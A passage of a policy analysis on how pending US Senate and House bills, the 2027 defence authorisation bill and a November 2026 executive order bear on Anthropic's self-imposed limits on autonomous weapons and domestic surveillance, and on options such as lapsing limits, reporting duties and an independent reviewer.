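Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon prompted several bills. By 11 March Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was drafting limits on both disputed uses, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Other Democrats introduced their own versions. The bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed has gone furthest, because the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into the defence authorisation bill for 2027.

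| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Effect on Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bars killing without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Bars AI spying on people in the US without a legal reason | Both would still go beyond the law |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Bars developing offensive fully autonomous weapons | Bars mass domestic surveillance | Both would mostly repeat the law |
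| Senate defence bill (mainly Coons and Reed) | Bars lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets conditions for other weapons | Bars using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the US | Weapons limit would split; surveillance limit would depend on the exceptions |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill shows that a statute can also repeat existing law. Responsible Statecraft summarises its surveillance rule as a ban on spying without a legal reason, which would leave an agency free to profile people from bought records if its lawyers considered that legal. But unlike Amodei's statement for Anthropic, the bill sets a threshold for AI weapons. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the military would have to show that an AI system for using force had an error rate no higher than that of trained human operators. The military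 would still have to decide which errors to count and under what conditions.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to writing Anthropic's limits into law. It would not cover defensive weapons, so a company that refused to help with a fully automatic missile shield would be setting a stricter limit than the law requires. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that no other senator had joined the bill when she announced it in June. She planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill.

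The committee's own text is more favorable to the Pentagon. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text would write the existing weapons review into law and urge the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. People would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The only categorical ban Liang describes is on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

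If this text became law, Anthropic's weapons ban would repeat the statute for any weapon that nobody could supervise or stop. But the company would find it harder to defend refusing a weapon that met the conditions, because the Pentagon could reply that Congress had considered such weapons and approved them. Today the Pentagon can cite only its own policy. Supporters of Anthropic who want Congress to act could therefore end up weakening the company's case.

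The surveillance ban sounds much stronger. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban that is not limited to mass surveillance. It names activities, so it could cover profiling whether the agency bought, intercepted or already held the records. Liang, however, finds the committee's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Without exceptions, the ban would stop military investigators from using AI to follow one suspected spy, which Congress is unlikely to want. Any exceptions would determine whether the ban covered Amodei's example of purchased records.

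Definitions could also change the result. S. 4697, also before the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", the definition might cover a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the shooting to a soldier, which is a kind of weapon Anthropic accepts.

### Will the defence bill pass?

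Slotkin saw the AI provisions' inclusion in the committee's starting draft as a sign of bipartisan agreement. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

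The bill then stalled, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, ten votes short of the 60 it needed. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version would create a programme for reporting AI failures. On autonomous weapons, the House Armed Services Committee's text mostly required the Pentagon to update its own directive. If negotiators chose the House's approach, the Pentagon could keep rewriting the rules, and Anthropic's ban would still go beyond the law by about as much as before.

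In mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on a final bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and legislators must start again.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). But Trump can veto what they pass. By the counts available on 12 November, Democrats and their allies held at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats. If every member voted, they could need as many as 35 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override a veto. A ban that Trump strongly opposes is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless it is part of a bill he needs, such as the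 defence act.

### Limits that lapse when Congress acts

A developer could promise to drop a limit once Congress decided the matter. This would partly answer the democratic objection, since the company's limit would apply only until Congress acted.

A limit that repeats the law hardly needs such a promise if the developer words the limit to change with the law. For a limit that goes beyond the law, the contract would have to define what counts as a decision by an elected body. If any statute on military AI counted, the Senate's defence bill might end Anthropic's weapons ban, even for a model that kept failing tests. If only a statute naming the exact use counted, the ban might never end. A fair definition would probably include a statute that expressly allows or forbids the use, but not one that only funds a programme that could include it.

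A limit that lapses once Congress votes suits Anthropic's surveillance argument better than its weapons argument. Amodei said the surveillance law had not caught up, and Congress can fix that by voting either way. The weapons argument rests on the model's reliability, which a vote can't change, so that ban should lapse when the model passes a test. Slotkin's comparison with trained operators would be a reasonable starting point for the test.

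The Pentagon could still object that a company sets the rule until Congress acts, which may take years. Defenders of a seller's freedom object that the company gives up too much. In Wiblin's view, a vote that permits a use does not oblige anyone to supply it, so a company with a moral objection would have no reason to drop its objection. A developer whose limit lapsed after such a vote would be deferring to Congress more than the law requires.

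### Reports to Congress

Congress could instead require the government to report disputed uses. The defence bills already contain reporting schemes, but these deal mainly with malfunctions. The Senate bill's scheme, for example, would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a scheme would not require anyone to report an AI that accurately profiled a million Americans from purchased records, because the AI would have worked as intended. A useful reporting requirement would cover any use whose legality no court had decided, and would make the agency hand over its legal reasoning.

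Reports could help legislators notice violations of limits that repeat the law, when the developer cannot see those violations. They would also make Congress less likely to leave a use undecided by accident when a limit goes beyond the law. If committees had read about AI profiling for three years and done nothing, their inaction would be somewhat stronger evidence that they accepted it. But if only a few members could read the reports, as with the secret interpretation of Section 215, inaction would be weak evidence of what elected representatives wanted.

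Because an agency may describe its own conduct generously, lawmakers could have the developer report too, but this became riskier on 20 November, when Trump signed Executive Order 14438. Contractors must now tell the White House immediately about any request from Congress concerning their work for the executive branch, and withhold communications that officials consider privileged. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) lists possible penalties, including loss of contracts and exclusion from future ones. Representative Jamie Raskin called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". The administration maintains that Congress may not seek information in ways that intrude on core executive functions.

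The order deals with requests from Congress, and a statute requiring regular reports would override it. But the White House could still claim that the Constitution protects some of the reports' contents from disclosure. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) describes how contractors could face contempt proceedings if they withhold information and lose business if they provide it. A developer facing both risks might send as little as it could.

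Two statutes forbid contractors from punishing employees who report suspected violations of law to members of Congress, and the order leaves both statutes unchanged. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that these statutes do not apply to intelligence agencies, where a developer's staff would be most likely to come across secret surveillance.

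### An independent reviewer

Congress could also create a reviewer with security clearance who can see how agencies use AI. Unlike an arbitrator named in a contract, this reviewer would get its authority from a statute and could examine every supplier's models.

A reviewer would help most with limits that repeat the law. The developer would no longer have to judge whether its customer was acting legally, so the government could not complain that a company was policing it. A reviewer could do much less about limits that go beyond the law. If no law forbids profiling people from purchased records, a reviewer who blocked it would be making policy without having been elected, as critics accuse Anthropic of doing. The reviewer could publish the facts and recommend a statute, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did with phone records.

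A President can disable a reviewer by removing its members. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to act. Congress could try to protect a new reviewer from dismissal, but presidents have challenged such protections in court with growing success.

The reliability of weapons is the best subject for independent review, because Congress can set a standard and experts can test whether a model meets it. The Senate bill would assign the testing to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Outsiders may doubt the results because the director works inside the Pentagon. The office may also lack the staff to do the testing, since Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for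 the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
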